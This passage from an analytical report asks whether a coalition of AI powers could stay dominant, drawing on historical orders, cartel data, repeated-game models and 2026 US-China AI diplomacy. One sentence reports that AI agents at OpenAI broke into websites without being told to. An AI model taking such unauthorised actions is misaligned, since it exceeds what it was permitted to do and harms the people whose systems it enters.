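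Kaufman and colleagues give two further reasons. First, copying a stronger state's methods usually harms powerful people at home, who block the reform. Second, as conquerors get better at administration and communication, they can hold more territory and turn it into more power. The second reason applies mainly to agricultural empires, where conquered farmland could feed more soldiers.

Waltz's theory fits the evidence better on land than at sea. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the last five centuries, European states often allied against a would-be hegemon on their continent, but much less often against the leading naval and trading power. As power at sea became more concentrated, the opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it. They attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets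 more than other great powers' territory.

An AI coalition that mainly sold services would resemble a sea power, and on this evidence it could expect fairly weak opposition. It would become less like a sea power once it began using those services to give orders.

### China and its neighbours, 1368–1841

For almost five centuries, China's emperors claimed authority over neighbouring kings, who sent envoys with tribute and received gifts, trading rights and formal recognition in return. The political scientist David Kang counts only two wars between China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 to the First Opium War with Britain. His count excludes China's many wars with the peoples of the northern steppe. It also excludes the Manchu invasions that forced Korea to submit in 1637, a few years before the Manchus took Beijing and founded their own dynasty. The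 tributary order survived because the Manchus took over the Chinese emperor's role in it.

Kang attributes the order's stability to China's greater power, the profits of trade and its neighbours' respect for Chinese civilisation. According to Oxford University Press, Chinese rulers also showed restraint and rarely tried to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan. Consent evidently mattered a good deal, but the emperors also asked for little. Korea and Vietnam ran their own affairs, and Japan sent no tribute after the mid-sixteenth century. An AI power that demanded changes in taxes, weapons purchases and votes would ask for much more, so the Chinese order is weak evidence that it could last as long.

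Outsiders ended the Chinese-led order. Britain defeated China in 1842, France took control of Vietnam in the 1880s, and Japan won a war in 1895 that forced China to give up its claims over Korea. Korea had not rebelled, and its court had asked for Chinese troops as late as 1894.

The Oxford article concludes that dominance needs legitimacy and common institutions as well as strength. In 2019 it suggested that the Trump administration's refusal to pay for such institutions might be a sign that American dominance was ending. Yet in 2026 the United States had most of the world's AI compute. A leading state can evidently lose interest in common institutions and still gain material strength, though seven years is too short to refute the article's argument about legitimacy.

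### The Concert of Europe, 1815–1854

The Concert of Europe is the closest historical match to a dominant coalition. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had defeated Napoleon together, and they admitted France to their meetings in 1818. All five feared revolution and another general war, and they settled many questions about smaller states without consulting them.

When Belgium rebelled against the Dutch king in 1830, for example, the five powers met in London, recognised it as independent and drew its border. The king refused the terms and held on to the citadel of Antwerp. Britain and France blockaded his coast, a French army took the citadel in 1832, and he accepted the terms in 1839. The powers did not always agree. Austria sent troops to put down a revolution in Naples in 1821, and France did the same in Spain two years later. Britain objected both times but did not fight to stop them.

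That tolerance ended in a dispute over the Ottoman Empire, a weak state in which several of the powers had interests. Russia went to war with it in 1853, and Britain and France joined the Ottoman side in March 1854. Even Austria turned against Russia, whose troops had saved the Austrian emperor from a Hungarian revolution five years earlier. The great powers still held occasional conferences after the Crimean War, so some historians date the Concert's end to 1914 rather than 1854.

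### European colonial rule after 1885

In the winter of 1884–85, fourteen states met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. A state that claimed a new stretch of coast had only to tell the others and establish some authority there, but the rules helped Europeans divide most of the continent without fighting one another. In 1890, at Brussels, the colonial powers also agreed to keep modern rifles out of most of tropical Africa.

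That second agreement was an early attempt by rival suppliers to deny a technology to the same customers, but Ethiopia got around it. Emperor Menelik II obtained rifles from France and Russia, and earlier from Italy, because each hoped for influence at his court. In 1896 his army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa. Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years because of its soldiers and because its enemies' rivals were willing to sell it weapons.

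The colonial powers' cooperation collapsed in 1914. Britain, France and Belgium went to war with Germany and took its African colonies, but almost no African or Asian colony became independent as a result. Colonial rule outlived the cooperation by more than forty years. The Second World War exhausted the European states, and Japan drove them out of South-East Asia for a time. India then gained its independence in 1947, and seventeen African countries followed in 1960. Robert Jackson, cited by Kaufman and colleagues, argues that the spread of nationalism and of the international norm of self-determination was also critical.

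Colonies were slow to benefit from the split among the great powers in 1914 because each already had a foreign garrison and administration, which kept rival powers out. A state that only rents its AI from abroad could benefit sooner. If its suppliers fell out, it could sign a contract with the other side within weeks.

### The Soviet bloc, 1948–1989

The Soviet Union controlled eastern Europe through its army, its influence over who led the local communist parties and, later, oil sold below the world price. The order survived revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, which Soviet troops crushed, and an attempt by Czechoslovakia's communist leaders to liberalise in 1968, which led the Soviets to invade.

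Soviet control of Eastern Europe ended when Moscow stopped enforcing it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reform a failing economy and improve relations with the West, made clear in 1988 and 1989 that he would not use force to keep the allied governments in power, and within a year nearly all of them had fallen. Political scientists disagree about whether such control is worth the expense. Kaufman and colleagues cite some who argue that modern conquests cost more to hold than they bring in, and others who argue the opposite.

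Moscow also tried withdrawing supplies, the method an AI supplier would use, but this did not bring defiant allies back where it could not send tanks. In 1948 and 1949 it cut trade with Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, had refused to take orders. Western governments lent him money and he stayed in power. In 1960 Moscow withdrew some 1,400 technical experts from China, many of whom took their blueprints home. This badly hurt Chinese industry during a famine, but China still refused to obey, and it tested its own atomic bomb in 1964. Yugoslavia could turn to the West, while China had a very large population and had already learned a good deal from the experts.

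### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Spies inside the American project had helped the Soviet scientists.

The United States got surprisingly little obedience from its four-year nuclear monopoly. During that time the Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and did not want to start another world war, so a threat to use them over Polish elections was hard to believe. A threat to suspend a cloud service is far easier to believe, so the nuclear monopoly is a better guide to how fast a rival can copy a technology than to how much its owner can demand.

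The later nuclear order has lasted much longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and all other members promise not to acquire them. After 56 years, only four states outside the treaty have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

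The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and joint pressure stopped it. Rivals can therefore keep a technology from third parties for a long time while competing over nearly everything else. The leading states have also used other countries' dependence on them to enforce the arrangement. In the mid-1970s South Korea, which relied on American troops, gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to reconsider the two countries' relationship.

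But the treaty covers a single issue, and the weaker states get something in return for their restraint. Members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and many have a nuclear-armed ally that has promised to protect them. The five powers cannot use the treaty to control other policies, such as Brazil's taxes. They maintain a monopoly together, but they do not dominate the other members by this report's standard.

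### Commercial cartels

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. There have been many more cartels than international orders, so economists can study them statistically. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006) reviews many such studies and finds that cartels last about five years on average. But few cartels are close to that average. Many collapse within a year, and many others last much longer, some for decades.

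The average lifespan of cartels varies with the sample. In *Evaluating Leniency*, Zhou reports that international cartels from the 1990s lasted eight years on average before breaking up, a figure taken from later work by Levenstein and Suslow. All these numbers come mainly from detected cartels. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, for instance, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) analysed more than 500 price-fixing cases that the US Justice Department brought between 1961 and 2013. Such data omit undetected cartels, which may well have lasted longer.

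Cartel members often cheat by secretly selling more than they agreed to, but Levenstein and Suslow consider new competitors and changing market conditions greater dangers. Their study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended because of defection, internal quarrels or new entrants. The risk of collapse rose after 1995, when governments began to pursue international cartels harder. Cartels that punished members for suspected cheating were also more likely to collapse, probably because cooperation was already failing by the time they needed to punish anyone.

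Prosecution by competition authorities was one of the main reasons the cartels in these samples ended, but no such authority can prosecute the United States and China for refusing to sell AI to the same countries. A coalition of states would therefore probably last longer than the average cartel, though new entrants or disputes over shares could still end it.

### What failed first

A coalition's dominance can fail because its members stop cooperating or the weak stop obeying. The cases show that it can also fail because the members lose their superiority to someone else.

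| Order | Period | Years | What held it together | What ended or preserved it | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian tributary order | 1368–1841 | about 470 | Chinese power, trade and modest demands | Defeat by industrial powers from outside | China's superiority |
| Concert of Europe | 1815–1854 | 39 | Fear of revolution and general war | The Crimean War | Cooperation |
| Colonial empires | 1885–1960 | 75 | Better weapons, agreed borders, foreign garrisons | World wars and nationalism | Cooperation, in 1914 |
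| Soviet bloc | 1948–1989 | 41 | Troops, party control, cheap oil | Moscow's refusal to use force | Cooperation with China; in eastern Europe, Moscow's will to enforce |
| American nuclear monopoly | 1945–1949 | 4 | A head start and secrecy | The Soviet bomb | American superiority |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | 56 so far | Alliances, inspections, rivals' shared interest | Still in force | Obedience, in a few states |
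| Cartels | various | 5 to 8 on average | Shared profits | Cheating, new entrants, prosecution | Cooperation or market control |

Dependent states often disobeyed in these orders, but their disobedience was seldom fatal to the order while the dominant powers were able and willing to respond. The Hungarians failed in 1956, while the East Germans succeeded in 1989 with less force, mainly because Moscow did not intervene as it had in Hungary. Resistance still matters because it makes control harder to maintain, which is one reason rulers eventually give up. This history suggests that an AI order would be in more danger from a conflict among the dominant states or firms, or from a newcomer with equally good technology, than from resistance by a few dependent states.

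The lengths of the periods in the table depend partly on the choice of dates. The colonial period lasted 90 years if it ended with Portugal's withdrawal from Africa in 1975, but 62 if it ended with Indian independence.

### What the cases can support as a base rate

Five of the six political orders in the table lasted more than 25 years, which sounds encouraging for anyone who wants to build another. But the relevant number for a coalition is how long the strong cooperated. The members of the Concert did so for 39 years, the colonial powers for 29 (from 1885 to 1914) and the nuclear powers, on this one issue, for 56 so far. That makes two breakdowns in 124 years. If the risk of breakdown is the same every year, the chance that a coalition survives *T* years is

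*e*<sup>−*Td*/*Y*</sup>

where *d* is the number of breakdowns and *Y* the number of years observed. For 25 years this gives 67%. With only two breakdowns to go on, however, a standard 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 23% to 95%.

The choice of cases adds further uncertainty, because short-lived orders rarely become famous enough to be counted. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide the states that lay between them, and the arrangement lasted 22 months. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union planned to manage defeated Germany together, but their cooperation had broken down by the end of 1947. Both arrangements began as agreements among strong states about the fate of weaker countries, though few people would think of either as an international order.

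| Comparison group | Breakdowns | Years observed | Chance of lasting 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert, colonial powers, nuclear powers | 2 | 124 | 67% |
| The same without the nuclear powers | 2 | 68 | 48% |
| All three plus the two short-lived agreements | 4 | 128 | 46% |
| Cartels with an average life of eight years | many | – | 4% |
| Cartels with an average life of five years | many | – | under 1% |

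The cartel rows underestimate even cartels' chances of lasting, because the formula assumes a constant risk of collapse, while many real cartels either collapse early or last a long time. A coalition that has survived its first few years might therefore be more likely to last than a new one. The historical cases are also not independent. The same few European powers ran both the Concert and the colonial empires, and the Second World War helped end one order in the table and create two others.

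The cases suggest that dominance lasting several decades is historically normal, and that it can't be ruled out by assuming the weak always combine. They also give reason for some scepticism about any particular coalition, because cooperation among rivals has often ended within a generation. They don't support a specific probability, such as 30% or 60%, for an AI coalition. A forecaster who starts from the nuclear treaty and one who starts from cartels will disagree by a factor of more than ten, and history alone can't settle which comparison is better.

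AI differs from the technologies behind these orders in some ways that could shorten a leader's dominance and others that could prolong it. A thief can copy an AI model in hours, whereas a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to track, so a lead in AI should be shorter. Chips also go out of date so quickly that an AI leader has to outcompete its rivals again every few years, which no Chinese emperor had to do to remain the strongest ruler in East Asia. But a supplier can shut off a rented model, whereas Moscow could not shut off Hungarian rifles in 1956. The leaders of the older orders also needed large numbers of soldiers and officials to carry out their commands, so none of these cases can show how long an order would last if machines did much of that work.

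## Can the powerful keep cooperating with one another?

No court or police force could enforce promises among the members of the Concert of Europe, or between the United States and China. Each member of a dominant coalition would keep its promises only as long as it gained more from keeping them than from breaking them. Game theory offers a simple way to work out when that is the case.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

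Suppose two AI powers agree not to supply any state that the other is pressuring. While both keep the agreement, each gains 3 units per period from the obedience of weaker states. A power that cheats by selling to a state its partner has cut off gains 5 in that period. The partner then never cooperates again, and each power gains 1 per period from then on.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 for how much a party values the next period's gains relative to this period's. Cooperation can last if

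3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of receiving 3 in every period, and the right side is the value of receiving 5 now and 1 in every later period. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. A cheater gains 2 units once and loses 2 in every later period, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted losses equal the gain.

The risk that an agreement will end lowers the discount factor, as impatience does. A government may value next year's gains at 0.95 of this year's but see a 20% chance each year that a new leader on the other side will scrap the agreement. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

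Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. If a breach goes unnoticed for *n* periods, the cheater collects 5 in each, and the condition becomes δ<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.5. The required discount factor rises to about 0.79 if the breach stays hidden for three periods and to about 0.89 if it stays hidden for six.

A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each power expects the other to cheat, both do best by cheating, and this can continue for as long as cooperation would have.

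### When cheating could win everything

In the simple game a cheater gains only once. A power that secretly built a far better AI system might gain much more. Suppose that cheating also brings a probability *q* of permanent dominance over the partner, worth 10 per period, and that a failed attempt leaves both with 1 per period as before. Cooperation now requires

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[10*q* + (1 − *q*)]/(1 − δ)

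which simplifies to *q* ≤ (4 − 2/δ)/9. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation fails once *q* exceeds about 0.20. Even unlimited patience raises the limit only to about 0.22. A patient power cares more about losing its partner's cooperation, but it also cares more about ruling for ever.

The table gives the highest *q* at which cooperation survives, for prizes of different sizes.

| Discount factor | Prize of 5 per period | Prize of 10 | Prize of 20 | Prize of 100 |
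|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.020 |

The payoffs in this table are invented to illustrate a mechanism. Nobody knows what permanent dominance would be worth or how likely a secret project would be to win it. But once the powers are fairly patient, the size of the prize matters much more than further patience. If governments come to believe that the winner of the AI race takes everything, even a 2% chance of winning could be enough for one of them to break an agreement.

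Some kinds of cheating also gain a state much more than others. Selling cloud services to a state under American pressure would earn China some money and goodwill but could hardly make it dominant worldwide, so the simple condition of 0.5 applies. Secretly training a much stronger model might bring dominance. A coalition might therefore deny AI to third countries and still collapse in a dispute over who was developing what.

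Fear of the consequences can partly make up for a lack of trust. If a failed bid for dominance led to war or sabotage in which the cheater lost 5 per period, the limit on *q* at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from 0.20 to 0.52. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a similar idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. That might keep the peace, but rivals can sabotage only projects they have noticed.

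### Partners who can be discarded

A coalition can also lose members because the others no longer need them. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member has a certain amount of power, any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise. A coalition lasts only if no smaller group inside it could expel the others and then last itself.

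Two unequal partners always fail this test, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can discard the weaker. Three partners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 hold together. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it foresees that its stronger partner would expel it next.

Small changes can upset such a group. If the member with strength 5 grew to 8, it would be stronger than the other two combined and could discard both. If a fourth partner with strength 6 joined the original trio, the first three would expel it even though it is the strongest, because they have 12 of the 18 units of power and can last without it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when members are nearly equal in strength, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last.

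Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, raises the same problem for a group of countries that uses AI to outgrow the rest of the world economically. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can leave the other 49 far behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start.

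But foresight does not always prevent the first exclusion. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, 100 people of nearly equal strength would not form a group of 51, because 31 of its members could later expel the other 20. They would form a group of 63, the smallest that holds more than half the power and would not later expel any of its own members. The remaining 37 people would still lose everything.

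Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of setting a precedent might not protect the excluded. People may accept the risk of being excluded next, as coup leaders accept the risk of being overthrown. A shared ideology, such as democracy, may unite the members and make a second split unlikely. The members might use AI to make promises that none of them can break. Or the dominant group might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing reasons.

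The United States and China have no shared ideology and no government above them to hold a coalition together. Their coalition would have to rely on its members' willingness to take risks, or on a technology for binding promises that does not yet exist. Ideology could more plausibly hold together an American-led coalition of democracies, though Washington's recent treatment of Britain suggests that a shared ideology gives junior members only modest protection.

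Still, the model of shrinking coalitions probably makes the two powers' cooperation look too fragile. It treats power as a single number and assumes that a majority can eliminate a minority. The United States has more than half of the AI computing power, so under the model it needs no partner, but it can't eliminate a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons. The two have to coexist as long as China could retaliate after any attack.

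The supply chain also gives smaller partners some protection. The United States can't discard the Netherlands while it needs Dutch chipmaking machines. That protection weakens when a stronger partner learns to make the product itself. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, for example, may slowly reduce America's need for Taiwan.

### Bargains that a shift in power undoes

Two powers that can't get rid of each other still have to agree how to divide the gains. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell explains why such bargains fail when both sides expect their relative power to change. The side getting stronger would like to promise not to demand more later. But nothing forces it to keep that promise, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still has good odds.

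In a simple example based on his reasoning, two powers divide gains of 1 unit per period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so all current and future gains are worth 10 units today. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fight destroys a fifth of it. A power with a 70% chance of winning can therefore expect 5.6 from fighting today. If its chance will drop to 30% next period, its rival will then offer it no more than 2.4. Even if it received all of this period's gains, peace would be worth only about 3.2 to it, so it fights.

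A slower decline leaves room for a deal. If the chance of victory drops from 70% to 65%, peace can be worth up to 5.7, slightly more than fighting. In this example, a bargain can hold if the chance drops by no more than about six percentage points per period. If fighting destroyed half of the gains, that limit would rise to about 14 points. Rivals can therefore keep a bargain through faster changes in power when war would be very destructive, especially if it would be nuclear.

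Fighting between AI powers could also mean an embargo or a cyberattack on data centres. American restrictions on chip sales to China resemble the early action that Powell describes, since a leader that fears losing its advantage has reason to use it first. China has a similar reason to act early if it expects an American breakthrough. The danger would be greatest if each government believed that waiting would favour the other.

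Powell's argument depends on what governments expect, so a slowdown in AI progress could calm relations even if the lead stayed the same size. The argument also doesn't predict conflict every time power shifts. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without fighting, partly because a war would have been so damaging and partly because Britain did not expect the United States to demand anything vital.

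### What AI could do to trust

If AI made cheating easier to detect, the powerful could keep cooperating with less patience. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that inspectors could monitor large training runs by tracking chips, because these runs need many specialised chips that few companies make. Governments could locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies, and follow new ones from the factory.

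Hardware-enabled guarantees would build part of the inspection into the chip. In one version, proposed by James Petrie and colleagues, a security processor sits in a sealed case with the AI chip. It checks the work sent to the chip and allows only what obeys certain rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. It can also disable the chip if someone breaks the seal. Any change to the rules needs both powers' digital signatures, so neither can lift a limit alone, even under a new president.

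This technology is not ready, and Scher and colleagues propose that human inspectors at first have regular physical access to the chips. Each side would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions of a back door in its H20 chips, which the company denied. If the Chinese government worries about ordinary American chips, it would be very unlikely to accept chips designed to block some uses unless its own engineers could examine them thoroughly. China's effort to make its own chips could reduce this distrust, but inspectors would then have to monitor a second supply chain.

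AI could also do some of the inspecting. A government might let an AI system read its secret code and report only whether it had found a breach, which would reveal much less than a visit by foreign engineers. This would work only if both rivals believed that nobody had tampered with the system.

Progress in software is much harder to monitor than chips. Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same equipment, and a few researchers can work on them without building anything a satellite could see. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Such methods have a mixed record. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for almost two decades after it joined the treaty that banned them, and it took defectors to reveal how large the programme was.

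In the repeated game, hidden progress delays punishment and may also increase the chance of winning outright. With a prize of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a breach that stays secret for three periods lowers the limit on *q* from 0.20 to 0.14. Sudden leads also raise Powell's problem. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to do AI research could produce far stronger systems within months or a few years. Relative power might then shift too fast for any compensation to offset.

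AI's effect on cooperation depends heavily on what drives AI progress. Rivals can monitor one another fairly well if the best systems still need enormous data centres, but an agreement would have to rely on much less reliable information if a few clever ideas matter more.

### The United States and China in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead regular talks on AI between their governments. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. They held the first session in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz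 (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round was due by November.

An alert channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Earlier in the year, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into websites without being told to. If American agents broke into a Chinese power grid in the same way, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, hoped that the November round would define serious risks and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report them.

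That round had not yet taken place, and so had produced no results, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November.

The Shenzhen meeting did produce one understanding. The next day Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. No written statement includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance,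 as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither side would easily find out if the other broke the promise.

The two governments are still competing over the technology itself. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected such rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures.

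China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, though it could have let the suspension expire. A researcher at the commerce ministry said that China was being patient with the United States but had "many options". This strategy is gentler than the permanent punishment in the repeated game, and it makes sense when governments can easily misread each other's actions. But a rival may learn how many small breaches it can get away with.

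The trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027, and it depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump praised Xi by telling him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An agreement that depends on its signatories staying in office has a low effective discount factor, because the future gains from cooperating are less certain.

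Trump has also made clear that he does not intend to share the lead. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026). If he believes this, he is competing for the largest prize, and that is when cooperation is hardest to maintain. He may be exaggerating, though, and he still allows Nvidia to sell China its second-tier H200 chips under licence.

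American confidence may have helped the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump has more freedom to approve discussions because Trump believes the United States is ahead. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the effect of Trump's confidence, a Chinese breakthrough could end the cooperation when it was most useful.

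None of the agreements so far covers other states' access to AI. Bessent treats the spread of Chinese models abroad as a threat, and China keeps offering them. Beijing also avoids presenting its dialogue with the United States as a way to govern other states. In September its foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position wins China friends among weaker states, so Beijing might abandon it if the two powers could reach a more profitable agreement. For now, they cooperate on accidents but still compete for customers, so dependent states have two suppliers.

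### Can the AI companies pace themselves?

The companies have a similar problem. Each may want everyone to slow down but fear losing money and influence if it slows down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk also supported Amodei. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

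Evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous project, but they don't limit how fast it develops the next model. The White House accord of 29 September doesn't limit that speed either. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to press reports. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

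Competition law makes a private agreement on pace risky. Under the Sherman Act, American courts treat some agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. They might judge a safety agreement more leniently, but few executives would want to be the first to test this in court. European law covers such agreements too. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the other two.

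Antitrust law does allow some cooperation between competitors. Companies may jointly ask their government to regulate them, and they can usually share safety research if they don't discuss prices or release dates. In the United States, the Defense Production Act also allows officials to organise voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

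Antitrust law can also be a convenient excuse. It doesn't prevent a single company from slowing down, and Bessent said in September that the laboratories could do so at any time (信報, in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). But a company that slowed down alone would give its rivals time to overtake it.

Companies in one country can cooperate more easily than states can, because their government can turn a shared promise into law and punish whoever breaks it. That would make cooperation among American developers fairly stable for as long as the US government wanted it, but the law would not bind their Chinese competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

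### A treaty led by the two powers

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would bind both countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They aim to prevent a catastrophe, and they believe a halt might have to last for decades.

The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, four times the draft's upper limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

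The limits also apply to the United States and China, which sets the draft apart from a plan to dominate others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also concede that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does.

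The two powers would nevertheless have a lasting privilege as the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the council can respond quickly. States that joined the agreement could receive security and access to AI infrastructure. Holdouts might face sanctions, and any that tried to build superintelligence might have their projects disrupted.

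This arrangement has a serious justification. If a single secret project could endanger everyone, a council of 190 governments might react too slowly, and an agreement that left out the two leading countries would achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues add that without global enforcement, even a US-Chinese halt would probably last only a couple of years, because the next closest developer would catch up.

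Dependent states would still have reason to worry. An authority that knows where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for has much of what it needs to cut off a chosen country. The council might begin by stopping dangerous training runs and later use its power to approve data centres to win votes or trade concessions. The nuclear powers have not turned their privilege under the Non-Proliferation Treaty into general command over other states. But that treaty's inspectors monitor nuclear material, which most of an economy can do without, whereas monitored data centres might run a country's banks and hospitals. The danger would be smaller if ordinary members could vote on exclusions, or if the council could act only on evidence of a prohibited training run, though either rule would slow its decisions somewhat.

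The two powers would also need a reason to obey their treaty. Fear of losing control of AI could be one, since a government has less to gain from winning the race if it expects its own system to act against it. If it thought there was an even chance that it would win and get nothing, a prize of 10 would be worth only 5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on *q* in the repeated game would rise from 0.20 to 0.44. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for such a treaty. In November 2026 Bessent was still arguing that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

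## Can the leaders keep their lead?

Even if the members of a dominant coalition never betray one another, they lose their power once outsiders can build equally good AI. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. With AI, a small early lead might instead grow until nobody can close it. Tom Davidson argues for this possibility in a 2025 essay for Forethought, although he calls the argument speculative and has doubts about parts of it.

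### Growth that speeds up with size

Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow equally fast keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, it stays that way. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), provided it automates physical as well as mental work. Today, a country can't quickly turn its income into more workers. With AGI, it could spend that income on computers and robots, then spend what they earn on more of them. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

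His charts use the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

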